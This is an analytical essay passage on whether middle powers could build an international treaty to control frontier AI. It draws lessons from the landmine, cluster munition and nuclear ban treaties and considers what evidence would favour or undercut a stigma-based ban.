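### Finland leads one call after leaving another treaty

Finland left the landmine ban on 10 January 2026. Eight months later, Finland and Norway led the call for control of frontier AI. Estonia and Latvia, which had left the landmine ban two weeks before Finland, also signed the call.

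Opponents of an AI treaty could point out that Finland kept its promise about mines until it felt threatened, and ask why its promises about AI should last any longer.

The two decisions are consistent, however, if Finland judges agreements by what they do for its security. It can make mines cheaply and believes it needs them against Russia. It is not building frontier AI, so rules for those who are would protect it and barely restrict it. The September call does not require Finland to give anything up. By this reasoning, Finland would welcome a treaty that bound the United States and China but would have little reason to join one that annoyed the United States and bound no developer.

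Norway has stayed in the landmine ban, but in 2016 it voted against negotiating a nuclear ban, partly because no nuclear-armed state supported one. The same objection would apply to a superintelligence ban that lacked the developers' support.

Fear could also break up an AI treaty after it had taken effect. If China, or a developer allied with Russia, seemed close to building superintelligence, European members might decide they wanted the United States to build it first. They could stop criticizing American companies, lift any restrictions they had imposed, and offer to host data centers, all without having to rebuild a stockpile. Members would be most likely to do this when the stigma mattered most.

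### A first step or a substitute

Middle powers could begin with something weaker than a ban, and several writers think this would prepare the way for stronger measures. According to the Just Security article, any treaty will have to build on national rules that are public, binding and open to review. In his article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir recommends two limited agreements: one requiring a human to authorize any use of lethal force, and one giving the major powers a direct line for crises involving automated systems. He argues that each country would benefit from these even if its rivals broke them, and that a record of keeping small agreements could make larger ones possible. Middle powers would help by drafting rules that neither superpower would accept from the other.

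Governments might treat a weak treaty as a reason to do nothing else. Polling by the AI Policy Institute offers some evidence that people react this way. In its survey, 57 percent of voters wanted to ban a local data center built without any AI-specific rules. When the same data center came with mandatory safeguards, support for a ban fell to 38 percent. Voters who have been promised safeguards may well stop asking for a prohibition. But the survey measured opinion at one moment, so it cannot show what voters would think if the safeguards later failed.

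Manufacturers and armies have often responded to the stigma on a weapon by offering a more respectable version of it. The United States replaced persistent mines with ones that destroy themselves, and defended its cluster shells by citing a low failure rate. Promises to pace AI development could serve the same purpose, letting a company continue toward superintelligence while appearing to have accepted the criticism. Such promises may be sincere. The American limits on mines were real, but they also made it easier to bring the weapon back.

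The earlier treaties give both sides some support. In May 1996 governments adopted a weak protocol on landmines, and its weakness helped persuade many of them to negotiate a ban elsewhere, which they completed 16 months later. Yet the protocol gave the United States rules it could follow while staying out of the ban, and most of those rules remained in place when Hegseth abandoned the stricter policy in 2025. The NPT's vague duty to disarm kept states without nuclear weapons waiting almost fifty years before they wrote a ban.

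There may not be much time to find out which of these an AI treaty would resemble. Miotti expects that the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years, as algorithms and chips improve. A framework convention that took a decade to produce firm limits could therefore come too late, even if it worked as intended. Aguirre, who welcomed the September calls for pacing and coordination, also warned that the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

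A weak agreement would be easier to defend as a first step if it created something a ban would need, such as trained inspectors, a register of advanced chips or compulsory incident reporting. It would also need a deadline for its members to negotiate limits. Without either, governments would mostly cite the agreement when campaigners asked for more.

### Evidence that would favor each view

Supporters of a stigma treaty would have a strong case if a developer gave up something valuable after governments had begun negotiating one. For example, it might cancel a training run that it had the chips and money to complete, and its managers might write in internal messages that they were worried about resignations or foreign customers. A company that stopped after a technical failure or a fall in its share price would be weaker evidence, because it would have had other reasons to stop. Private remarks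 by American or Chinese officials who resented the stigma would be especially convincing, as Dulles's were about the nuclear taboo.

Their case would also be stronger if a country with a real stake joined. A British ban that applied to Google DeepMind would be stronger evidence than signatures from fifty countries with no frontier developer. So would researchers turning down well-paid jobs in large enough numbers that companies had to change their plans.

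The sceptics' case would be stronger if developers agreed on limits but always set them above what they could build. It would be stronger still if treaty members hosted training runs for companies outside the treaty, or if another serious break-in led only to better sandboxes. If support for a ban fell sharply after Congress passed safety standards, that would suggest the standards had taken the place of a ban.

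Some legislators have asked the British government to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. If it does, the effort could provide an early indication. A refusal by the United States or China would reveal little, since it is widely expected. Whether Britain and the September signatories then acted without them would be more informative.
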